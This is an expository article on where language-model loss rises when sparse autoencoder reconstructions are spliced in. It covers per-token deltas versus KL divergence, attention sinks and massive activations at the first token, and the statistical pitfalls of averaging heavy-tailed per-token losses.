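# Where in a text the loss rises when sparse autoencoder reconstructions replace a language model's activations

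## Splicing a reconstruction into a model and measuring the loss at each token

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, is a small neural network that reconstructs a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, train SAEs in the hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role. The reconstruction is never exact, so evaluators put it back into the language model in place of the original activations, let the model finish its run, and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) calls this increase in loss a key evaluation metric. Evaluators usually report it as an average over many tokens, which doesn't show where in the text the extra loss occurs.

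### What the autoencoder rewrites

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. For each token in the text, the model holds a long vector of numbers, which starts as a fixed code for that token. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

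The MLP layers process each token's vector separately. The attention layers move information between tokens by adding to one token's stream a weighted mixture of what other tokens' streams contain. In models that generate text, attention is causal, meaning that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so information travels only forwards through the text. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced this architecture, describes the mask that enforces this.

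An SAE takes the vector x at one chosen place in the model, one token at a time. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write its two halves like this:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which produces a list of feature values that is far longer than x and almost entirely zeros. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by that feature's learned direction (a column of W_dec), then adds the results and a constant vector to get x̂, the approximation of x. The function σ determines which features stay active. The TopK rule keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to GPT-4. The JumpReLU rule, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues,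 2024), sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold learned for that feature and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 46,080 features on the 768-dimensional activation vectors of GPT-2 small. One SAE they examined closely had an average of about 69 features active per token.

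### The splice

Splicing means replacing the activations at one site with their reconstructions and running the rest of the model on those. In order:

1. Run the unmodified model on a text. Keep its next-token probabilities at every position, and the activation vectors at the chosen site.
2. Pass each of those vectors through the encoder and the decoder.
3. Put the reconstructions where the original vectors were. Nothing in the earlier layers changes.
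4. Run the remaining layers, with their weights as before, and collect the new probabilities.
5. Compare the two sets of probabilities, token by token.

In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations*, Anders and Bloom (2024) spliced sparse autoencoder reconstructions into GPT-2 small, one layer at a time, using 100,000 tokens of web text. They subtracted the loss of the ordinary run from that of the modified run separately at each position in the text.

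The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it before it appeared. If x_t is the token that actually stands at position t, the per-token delta there is

delta(t) = log p_original(x_t | earlier text) − log p_spliced(x_t | earlier text)

With natural logarithms, the delta is measured in nats, and a delta of 0.69 means the splice halved the probability of the true token. Some deltas are negative, which means the spliced model gave the true token a higher probability than the original did. Anders and Bloom used 1,000 prompts from Lambada, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, and found that the reconstruction could raise or lower the log-probability of the right answer depending on the layer.

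The spliced loss increase is the mean of the deltas over all measured tokens. For the SAE with 69 active features from Braun and colleagues, it was 0.145 nats, in a model whose ordinary loss was 3.139. In the geometric mean, the spliced model gave the true token about 87% of the probability the original gave it. A delta of 1.45 nats on every tenth token and zero on the others could also produce the same 0.145.

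The change in loss goes by several names. Lieberum and colleagues call it delta LM loss, and Delisle and Tan (2026) call it splice cost in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it CE degradation, where CE stands for cross-entropy, the technical name for the loss. The sign also varies between papers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) subtracts the patched loss from the original loss, so a more negative number is worse in that paper.

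Many evaluations rescale the increase into a score. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define "loss recovered" so that 1 means no damage and 0 means as much damage as setting the activations to zero. In the residual stream, zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2% on a scale of this kind, but splicing it in raised GPT-4's loss to what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The increase in nats is harder to interpret at first, but it avoids this inflation.

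### When the loss stays put and the prediction moves

The per-token delta involves one probability only, that of the token which happened to come next. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and has just read "The cat slept on the". The next token in the text is "mat". The numbers here are invented:

| Possible next token | Original probability | Spliced probability | Delta if this token came next |
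|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| floor | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 |
| roof | 0.10 | 0.60 | −1.79 |
| rug | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The delta at this position is exactly zero, although the model's favourite continuation has changed from "floor" to "roof". Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, points to cases of this shape as a reason not to rely on loss alone. The usual remedy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole of the two distributions:

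KL(t) = Σ_v p_original(v) × log( p_original(v) / p_spliced(v) )

where v runs over the vocabulary. In the example it comes to 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.1 × 1.79, or about 0.90 nats. The sum is also the average of the last column of the table, weighted by the original probabilities. In other words, the KL divergence at a position is the delta one would expect there if the original model's own distribution generated the next token. It is never negative, and it removes the luck of which token the writer of the text chose.

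The loss difference and the KL divergence are different quantities, as the "mat" row shows, but the discussion beneath Anders and Bloom's post ended in agreement that they are the same. They are easy to confuse because the loss on a token is itself a KL divergence, measured from a distribution that puts all its weight on the true token. But subtracting one such divergence from another doesn't compare the two models' distributions with each other.

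Whether KL or the loss delta is the better measure depends on what one wants from an SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) favours looking at both, since KL covers the model's whole distribution and "not just point estimates". Under Gurnee's post, one commenter argued that a faithful reconstruction ought to preserve all the token probabilities. Another doubted this, arguing that a lower probability for the correct token is good evidence that the splice lost something real, while shifts among the wrong tokens may be noise that needs no explanation. The second commenter then acknowledged a difficult case, where the model is confidently wrong and the splice changes how it is wrong. The delta is the natural measure for locating extra loss because it is what evaluators average, but a delta of zero doesn't prove that the splice had no effect at that position.

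### Replaced positions and scored positions

The SAE reconstructs each token's vector separately, so each reconstruction error occurs at a specific token. The replaced position is the token whose vector the evaluator swapped for a reconstruction. The scored position is the token whose prediction loss the evaluator measures. The two positions may be the same, but they can also be far apart.

Attention carries reconstruction errors to later tokens. When a later token attends to a replaced one, it takes in a mixture that includes the inaccurate reconstruction. The error can also change how much attention the replaced token receives, which changes every other token's share because the attention weights sum to one. An error at position s can therefore raise the loss on the token at s + 1 and on any later token, but it cannot affect the prediction of x_s or of anything earlier. (Some authors, including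 Gurnee, index a prediction by the position that produces it. Under that convention, a replaced position can affect its own prediction and all later ones.) If the splice comes after the last attention layer, no more information passes between tokens, so an error at s can affect only the prediction of the next token.

In GPT-2 small, Gurnee replaced only the activation vector of token 32 and measured the KL divergence over the next 16 tokens in 16,000 texts. The SAE reconstruction increased the divergence more than a random change of equal size. This gap persisted through the following tokens, and its size depended on how early in the model the vector was replaced.

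The example below uses the text "Einstein was born in Germany", which has five tokens if each word is one token and there is no special token in front. We can score four of the model's predictions against this text. An evaluator replaces only one vector in each of the first four rows and replaces all of them in the last row. The numbers are again invented.

| Replaced position | Squared error of the reconstruction | Delta at "was" | Delta at "born" | Delta at "in" | Delta at "Germany" |
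|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 8 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| was | 1 | – | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| born | 1 | – | – | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| in | 2 | – | – | – | 0.06 |
| all five | 13 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.33 |

The vector for "Germany" has a squared error of 1, which brings the total to 13, but this error doesn't affect the loss here because no scored token comes after it.

An ordinary evaluation yields only the last row, where the mean increase is 0.35 nats and 95% of the increase falls on "Germany". The SAE reconstructs the vectors near the end well, but it reconstructs "Einstein" imprecisely. That error barely raises the loss on "was", which could follow almost any name, but raises it a lot on "Germany", four tokens after "Einstein", because that prediction depends on whose birthplace is meant. Someone who only plotted loss by position might conclude that the SAE reconstructs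 late tokens badly. Tracing the increase to "Einstein" requires the upper rows, which come from runs that replace some positions and leave others intact. The effects in those rows don't simply add up. The "Germany" column sums to 1.30, while the full splice gives 1.33, because later layers respond differently to several errors together than to each one alone.

### Error in the activations themselves

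There is a cheaper measure of an SAE's quality that needs no second run of the model. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is, in the form that Delisle and Tan give it,

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation and E stands for the average over tokens. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than giving the mean vector every time. If the five vectors in the example had a total squared distance of 130 from the mean, the FVU would be 13/130, or 0.10. "Einstein" supplies 8 of the 13. A few tokens, most often the first, carry massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates, and these can dominate both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

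FVU measures only the size of the error at the replaced positions, not its effect on later layers, so it may not track the loss. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU for SAEs on the residual stream and for SAEs on the output of a single attention or MLP layer, but a consistently higher loss increase for the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because one layer's output is only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it is a small error in what the later layers receive.

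Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to keep the model's output distribution close to the original, with no term for reconstructing activations. One such SAE increased the loss by 0.144 nats, almost the same as the 0.145 of its conventional counterpart, but used 27.5 active features per token instead of 69.4. Its reconstruction error was much worse at every layer they checked.

For real models and real text, one open question is where the loss rises most. It could be at early or late positions, at positions beyond the length of text on which the SAE was trained, at rare tokens, or at a small share of tokens with large increases. Other open questions are which replaced positions cause the rise, especially whether the first token does, and how much of this detail is hidden when evaluators average over tokens or leave some out.

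## Why the first token and some delimiters carry massive activations

In most language models, the activation vector of the first token in a text has a much larger norm than the others and is nearly the same whatever the token is. Later tokens attend heavily to it. An SAE error in this vector can therefore affect every later prediction, as can an error at certain periods and newlines. How much such an error raises the loss depends on how the model builds the vector and how later layers use it.

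### Attention sinks and massive activations

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the attention part of this effect while trying to run models on endless text. To save memory, they let the model attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. On a long book, this gave Llama-2-13B a perplexity (the exponential of the mean loss) of 5,158, or a loss of 8.55 nats per token. Keeping the book's first four tokens visible alongside the latest 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40, or 1.69 nats per token. Replacing those four tokens with newlines gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

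Xiao and colleagues called these tokens attention sinks. An attention layer has several heads, each of which computes its own weights over the tokens available to it. The softmax function makes the weights sum to one, so they can't all be zero, even when no earlier token is relevant. Xiao and colleagues argued that training leads the model to put the surplus weight on the first tokens because nearly every later token can attend to them.

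Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the vectors at these positions contain a few extremely large values. For a short sentence, one layer of LLaMA2-7B produces about 40,000 activations with a median magnitude of 0.2. At most four of them are massive, and in one example these were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The massive values were always in the same two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or newline. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed roughly constant until layer 30 of 32.

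Setting these four numbers to zero where they first appeared sent the perplexity on WikiText to infinity, while zeroing four ordinary activations didn't change it. Replacing the four numbers with their averages over other texts also left the perplexity unchanged, at 5.47. The model therefore depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text.

### From the first position to a huge value

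*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, traces how massive activations arise in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. Its explanation starts with causal attention, under which the first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of exactly 1. For this token, the attention layer reduces to multiplication by a matrix that is the same in every text. At any other position, the output is a mixture of several tokens in proportions that change from text to text.

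The fixed matrix pushes almost any first token towards one direction, s. Sun and colleagues (2026) tested every item in the vocabulary at the first position. Depending on the model, between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose starting codes had barely changed during training.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, add a reason why the first position stands out. An average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. In their simplified model, the vectors that a head averages have length 1 and a cosine of c with a common axis. If the attention weights are p_i, the expected squared length of the average is

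c² + (1 − c²) Σ p_i²

The first token can attend only to itself, so its single attention weight is 1 and the squared length of the weight vector is also 1. At later tokens, spreading the weights over several tokens makes the squared length smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the first layer's attention output had a length of 0.87 at the first token and 0.59 sixty-four tokens later.

An early MLP layer then turns the direction s into a huge value. In Llama models, this layer computes two sets of linear functions of its input, multiplies them pairwise and passes the products through a matrix. (One set also goes through a nonlinear function, but for these tokens it changes almost nothing.) Each output coordinate is therefore close to a quadratic function of the input. For the few coordinates that become massive, a single direction dominates this function, and it is nearly the same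 direction s for all of them:

y_k ≈ g_k (s · h̃)² = g_k · d · cos²(angle between s and h̃)

Here h̃ is the normalized input, which has length √d, d is the number of coordinates, and g_k is a very large gain. This term is zero for a token whose vector is perpendicular to s, but enormous in all the affected coordinates if the vector is well aligned with s. The gains also fix the ratios between the values in those coordinates. The four values in LLaMA2-7B fit this, since 2,622/1,547 (about 1.69) and 802/477 (about 1.68) are nearly equal.

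In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that a single coordinate of the MLP layer's input controls whether the massive activations appear, and that the coordinate's location is fixed for each model.

Since each layer adds to the residual stream, the values persist until later layers cancel them. The middle layers add values to these coordinates that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end of the model, one or a few layers write values of about the same size with the opposite sign, and the vector returns to an ordinary length. An SAE at a middle layer therefore has to reconstruct massive activations, while one before the early MLP layer doesn't.

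### What normalization does to the vector

Before each attention and MLP layer, a Llama model rescales the vector h to a standard length:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

(The real formula also has a learned scale for each coordinate, which one can fold into the next weight matrix.) Now write the activation at a sink token as a large multiple of a fixed direction plus a remainder, h = a·u + r. The direction u has length 1 and points along the massive coordinates, a is large and positive, and r is perpendicular to u. Everything specific to the token and its text is in r or in small variations of a. Then

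RMSNorm(h) = √d · (a·u + r) / √(a² + ‖r‖²) = √d · (u + r/a) / √(1 + ‖r‖²/a²)

As a grows, r/a goes to zero and the result approaches √d · u, a constant. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values together have a length of about 3,000. If the remainder has a length of 30, it contributes a part of length only 0.64 to the normalized vector, which has a length of 64. Two sink tokens with completely different remainders would then be at most about one degree apart. Sun and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of different sink tokens had cosine similarities close to 1 after the early MLP layer. GPT-2 uses an older normalization that also subtracts the vector's mean, but Sun and colleagues (2024) point out that the large values dominate the denominator there too.

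### How attention heads use the constant vector

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each normalized vector. It scores an earlier token against a later one by taking the dot product of the later token's query and the earlier token's key. The softmax turns these scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. The sink's normalized vector is constant, so its key is constant too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so those heads put most of their weight on the sink by default.

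The first token's key draws attention because of its direction rather than its length. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are shorter than those of other tokens, even though its activation vector is much longer. Because the value is short, a head attending to the sink adds very little to the residual stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token, which has the shortest value. In a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to the BOS token.

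Barbero and colleagues think this protects the model from mixing tokens too much. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the BOS token.

Massive activations are one way to produce attention sinks, but sinks can also form without them. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and 46.0% of heads had a sink. Adding a second normalization at the output of each layer cut the largest activation to 520 but left sinks in 44.7% of heads. Computing the training loss only at positions beyond 1,024 raised the largest activation to 38,470 but reduced the share of heads with a sink to 13.0%. Identifying which tokens are sinks in a particular model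 therefore requires looking at the attention weights as well as the activations.

### Periods and newlines

A period in the middle of a text can attend to earlier tokens, so its activation must reach the direction s some other way. Sun and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the learned scales in the normalization. The embeddings of delimiters such as the period point in nearly the same direction as the vector of scales, so normalization makes them unusually long. In several early heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before. Its attention output is therefore close to what it would be at the first position, and the MLP layer amplifies it in the same way.

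Peng and colleagues describe an intervention by Li and colleagues in which blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens turned it into a sink, but lengthening its vector did not. This supports the idea that a token becomes a sink because it is isolated from earlier tokens. But self-attention doesn't explain why only the first period or newline carries massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, since later periods start from the same embedding.

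The tokens that carry massive activations differ between models. According to Sun and colleagues (2024), GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B have massive activations only at the first token. Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B also have them at various delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". In Mixtral-8x7B, most of these tokens fall early in a 4,096-token text.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model can store a constant at a delimiter without losing much information, because delimiters carry little meaning. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers (2026)* qualifies this, noting that punctuation tokens often collect information from the text before them. An SAE error at a period might therefore damage both an attention sink and a summary of the sentence.

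### Models with and without a BOS token

Llama and Mistral models place a BOS token before every text. Qwen and Pythia models don't, but they still form a sink at the first position, whatever token is there. Peng and colleagues used texts of up to 64 tokens to test how removing the BOS token affects models trained with it. The sink rate is the percentage of heads that give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention.

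| Model | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7 | 89.4 | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3 | 79.5 | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5 | 1.9 | 2.44 | 2.39 |

In the Llama models, the drop comes almost entirely from the first two layers. From the third layer on, the first ordinary token acts as the sink instead. In Mistral, the sink nearly vanishes without the BOS token, yet the loss goes down slightly. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding attention window, which moves past the first token in long texts, so the model has to learn other ways of switching heads off.

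Leaving out the BOS token changes which vector the SAE must reconstruct accurately. The massive activations move to a content token in Llama, and the first-position sink mostly disappears in Mistral.

Training practice also affects which tokens act as sinks. Llama-2's training data had BOS tokens, but the developers added them before cutting the text into chunks, so the first position usually held a random token. Xiao and colleagues think this is why Llama-2's sink spans several initial tokens. When they trained small models with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, keeping that one token was enough.

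GPT-2 small, the model in several of the splicing studies, forms its attention sink differently. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows that the first MLP layer turns the vector for position 1 into massive values in three of the 768 coordinates. On average, 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a text went to the first position. Erasing the first token's embedding left this share unchanged, but replacing its position vector with the second token's cut the share to 2%.

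Some recent designs give each head its own learned sink, which competes with the real tokens for attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention (2026)* tested this and found that the first token still received substantial attention in several heads. The final model does not include the learned sink.

### What this predicts for splicing

Suppose an SAE replaces the vector h at a sink token with h + e. Split the error e into a part along h and a part e⊥ perpendicular to it. If the error is small compared with h, the normalized vector changes by about

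√d · e⊥ / ‖h‖

Peng and colleagues derived this for the small changes that training makes to a vector, but the algebra is the same for a reconstruction error. The part of the error along h has no effect because normalization removes length, so an SAE that reproduces the vector at 90% of its length gives the next layer the same input as before. The effect of the perpendicular part is inversely proportional to the length of h. An error of length 30 turns a vector of length 3,000 by at most 0.6 degrees, even though the error is more than twice as long as an ordinary vector in LLaMA2-7B, which has coordinates around 0.2 and a length of only about 13.

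The first prediction is that small relative errors at a sink token give a low FVU and do little harm to the next layer's input. The experiment with averages in LLaMA2-7B is consistent with this. The largest value varies between texts with a standard deviation of 141 around a mean of 2,557, and removing that variation did not hurt the model's performance.

The second prediction is that an error which turns the fixed direction, or weakens it until it is no longer much larger than the remainder, can redirect attention at all later tokens, because they all use the sink's key and value and so receive the same error. As an example with invented numbers, take a head whose score for the sink is 2, and suppose a vector of equal length in the direction of the error would score −6. A turn of 10 degrees changes the score to 2 cos 10° − 6 sin 10°, or 0.93. If the sink had 80% of the weight, it now has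 58%, and the weight on every other token slightly more than doubles. The value also changes, and because a sink's value is normally short, even a small turn can alter it by a large proportion. Yet the squared error that a 10-degree turn causes at the sink is only 3% of the vector's squared length.

A low enough FVU would rule out a typical turn of that size. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that left only 0.04% of the variance unexplained. If the tokens with massive activations account for nearly all of the variance, the average turn at those tokens can't be much more than one degree. But completely losing the fixed direction at one sink in 10,000 would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the FVU. The total also hides errors elsewhere, since the same SAEs left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. An FVU computed without the sink tokens isn't affected by turns at them.

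The effects on the normalized vector and on the scores follow from the definitions. How much the loss rises is conjecture, because it depends on which way real SAE errors point and on whether other tokens can take over as sinks. Losing the massive activations can be catastrophic, as zeroing them in LLaMA2-7B shows. The closest evidence on changing their direction comes from Ran-Milo and colleagues, who swapped the direction of the positional signal between the first two tokens of GPT-2 small while keeping its size. Attention to the first position fell to 6% of its normal level. They didn't report the effect on the loss, though, and a model can lose its first-position sink and still predict short texts just as well, as Mistral does without its BOS token.

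The idea that a damaged sink would make the SAE's other errors worse is also only a conjecture. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit mixing between tokens. If they are right, weakening a sink should let the reconstruction errors at ordinary tokens spread further.

The length of the reconstructed vector may matter again near the end of the model. The late layer that cancels the massive activation receives a normalized vector, so it should write nearly the same correction whatever the original length. If the SAE reconstructed an activation of 3,000 as 2,700, about 300 would remain with the opposite sign after the correction. In Llama 3 8B, the cancelling layer is the last one, so the leftover could affect only the prediction made from the sink token. In Llama 2 7B, one more attention layer follows, so the leftover could still affect later tokens.

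If the second prediction is right, a badly reconstructed first token would raise the loss at scored positions throughout the text, not only at the next few.

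## What an average loss can and cannot show

Very different sets of per-token deltas can have the same mean. If the total loss over 1,000 predictions rises by 80 nats, the mean increase is 0.08 nats. The loss might rise by 0.08 nats on every token, which lowers the probability of each correct token by about 8%. It might instead rise by 8 nats on each of ten tokens and stay the same on the other 990. The median delta is then zero, but the probability of the correct token falls about 3,000-fold in ten places, for instance from 30% to 0.01%.

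The mean shows that the text as a whole has become less probable by a factor of e⁸⁰, but not which of the two cases occurred.

### Text length and cancellation

The mean increase in loss also depends on how many tokens of each text the evaluator scores. Suppose a splice raises the loss by 1 nat on each of ten early tokens in every text and has no effect afterwards. This adds 10/128, or 0.078 nats, to the mean over 128 tokens, but only 0.0098 nats over 1,024 tokens. If the splice instead raises the loss by 0.1 nats on every token after the 128th, the shorter evaluation shows no increase and the longer one shows 0.088 nats. When Delisle and Tan spliced an SAE into GPT-2, their 256 sequences averaged only 69 predictions each, so a mean increase of 0.0805 nats came to about 5.5 nats per sequence.

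Negative deltas cancel positive ones in the mean. If the loss rises by 1 nat on half the tokens and falls by 0.84 on the other half, the mean increase is again 0.08 nats, although every correct token's probability has more than doubled or more than halved. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) describe this effect in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, which studies models compressed by quantization, a method that stores a model's numbers at lower precision. They plotted the change in log-probability for each token of a WikiText dataset under four quantization schemes. The changes looked like symmetric noise, which they note leaves the mean loss unchanged however large it is. They therefore recommend reporting the KL divergence as well.

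There is a limit to this cancellation, though, because the spliced model's probabilities must sum to one. If delta(v) is the delta that token v would have if it came next, then

Σ_v p_original(v) × exp(−delta(v)) = Σ_v p_spliced(v) = 1

On text that followed the original model's probabilities, exp(−delta) would average 1. If the deltas were Gaussian, their mean would have to equal half their variance, so a standard deviation of 0.4 nats would imply a mean increase of 0.08 nats. The loss could fall by 8 nats or more on at most one token in 2,981, but no such cap applies to rises of that size. Real text follows the model's probabilities only roughly, so these limits are approximate.

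A token's loss can't fall below zero, so it can improve by at most its original value. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), about 55% of the tokens in long reasoning texts had a loss below 0.1 nats even before the model trained on such texts. The loss on those tokens could fall by less than 0.1 nats but rise by much more.

KL divergences are never negative, so they can't cancel, but their mean still hides how unevenly they fall. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with the originals. She measured the unevenness with a ratio:

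J = mean(√KL) / √(mean KL)

J measures how evenly the KL divergence is spread across tokens. It is 1 if every token has the same divergence, and √f if a fraction f of the tokens share the divergence equally and the rest have none. The typical value was 0.38 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.75 on natural text. J would take these values if 14% of the tokens on GSM8K and 56% on natural text shared all the divergence equally.

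This unevenness can make mean KL rank models in the wrong order. Felicio compared pairs of compressed copies whose rates of changed top predictions differed by at least 10%. When the two copies came from different models and texts, the one with the lower mean KL had the higher rate of changed predictions in 10.8% of pairs, compared with only 0.2% for copies of the same model on the same text. These models were compressed rather than spliced, but evaluators average KL over tokens in the same way for both.

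### Heavy tails and sampling error

When a distribution has a heavy tail, rare extreme values contribute much of the total, so a sample's mean depends on how many of them it happens to include. In the uniform case, every delta is the same, so one token is enough to find the mean exactly. In the case with ten damaged tokens, the deltas have a standard deviation of about 0.8 nats, ten times their mean. If each token independently had a 1% chance of an 8-nat increase in loss, the standard error over 1,000 tokens would be 0.025 nats, and a 95% interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.13 nats. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean would take about 9,900 tokens. A sample of 100 tokens would have a 37% chance of containing no damaged token.

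Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, uses a number κ to measure how slowly a mean settles. The typical deviation of a sum of n values grows as n^(1/(2−κ)). For Gaussian values κ is 0, so the error of the mean shrinks as 1/√n. At κ = 1, averaging doesn't reduce the error. Taleb's table gives κ for sums of 30 values from two distributions whose tails fall as the inverse cube. It is 0.19 for the symmetric one (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) and 0.32 for the one-sided one (a Pareto distribution). By this definition, matching the precision of 30 Gaussian observations takes about 45 observations from the symmetric distribution and 65 from the one-sided one. (Taleb's own figures, 120 and 543, come from an approximate formula that overstates the number needed.) If the one-sided tail falls only as the inverse 1.5 power, it takes several hundred observations.

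These calculations assume independent observations, which tokens from the same text are not. They share a topic and a style, and an error in the vector of an attention sink can affect every later prediction in that text. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard correction from survey sampling. If a text has n tokens and the correlation between two of its deltas is ρ, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of

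1 + ρ(n − 1)

With texts of 1,024 tokens and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 11.2. An evaluation on 100,000 tokens is then as precise as one on about 8,900 independent tokens.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that needs no estimate of ρ. Miller wrote it for comparing two models on questions that share a passage, but it fits deltas grouped by text:

SE = (1/N) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (delta_ic − mean delta) )² )

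Here i runs over the tokens of text c, and N is the total number of tokens. The formula adds up the deviations within each text before squaring them, so damage that clusters in a few texts raises the standard error. Suppose the 1,000 predictions come from ten texts of 100 tokens, and all ten damaged tokens are in the same text. The deviations sum to 72 in that text and to −8 in each of the others, so the standard error is 0.076 nats. This is three times the value for independent tokens, and the 95% interval now includes zero. Miller found a similar ratio in real data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error of a model's score was 3.05 times the uncorrected one.

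Ten texts are too few for this formula to be reliable. According to *GYROval*, the usual minimum is about 50 groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. An evaluation on 100,000 tokens in windows of 1,024 has only 98 texts.

Another method is to resample whole documents. *GatedV* (2026), which compares two language model designs, draws 2,000 random samples of the test documents with replacement and recomputes the token-averaged loss difference for each. The middle 95% of these differences forms the interval. Delisle and Tan resample articles the same way to check their rankings of SAE features, but they report their loss increases without intervals.

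### Percentiles of the loss

Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, tested whether percentiles of the per-token loss track a model's quality better than the mean does. They studied language models in general, without SAEs. In the first of two experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 120 invented facts, each in 20 phrasings, and tested it on ten new phrasings per fact. Between the fourth and twelfth passes through the data, the mean loss rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346 nats, but accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 84.8%, and the median loss fell to about 0.0001. The rise in the mean came from the upper tail of the per-token losses. In the worst cases, the phrasing had an unusual format, such as a sentence ending in a blank, and the model predicted a question mark instead of the answer.

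The second experiment deliberately changed the shape of the loss distribution. Guo and colleagues trained small models on children's stories to imitate a "teacher" model of the same size. Some of these small models learned only from the teacher's K most probable tokens at each position. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated 200 continuations by each model from 1 to 5.

| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Rating |
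|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, K = 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, K = 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The student with K = 5 had the worst mean loss and the best rating, though its lead over the teacher was within the margin of error. Its loss exceeded 10 nats on 2.9% of tokens, compared with 0.4% for the teacher. The extra 2.5% of tokens contribute at least 0.25 nats to the student's mean loss, about as much as the 0.27-nat gap between the two models' means.

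Across 15 checkpoints of the teacher and its students, the rank correlation with the rating was −0.91 for the median loss but only −0.19 for the mean. Among 18 checkpoints that differed only in size, learning rate and training time, however, the mean did as well as the median. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the mean, the median and the 95th percentile together and checking whether all three rank models in the same order. They still consider the mean the right measure of likelihood, fidelity to a distribution and calibration on rare tokens.

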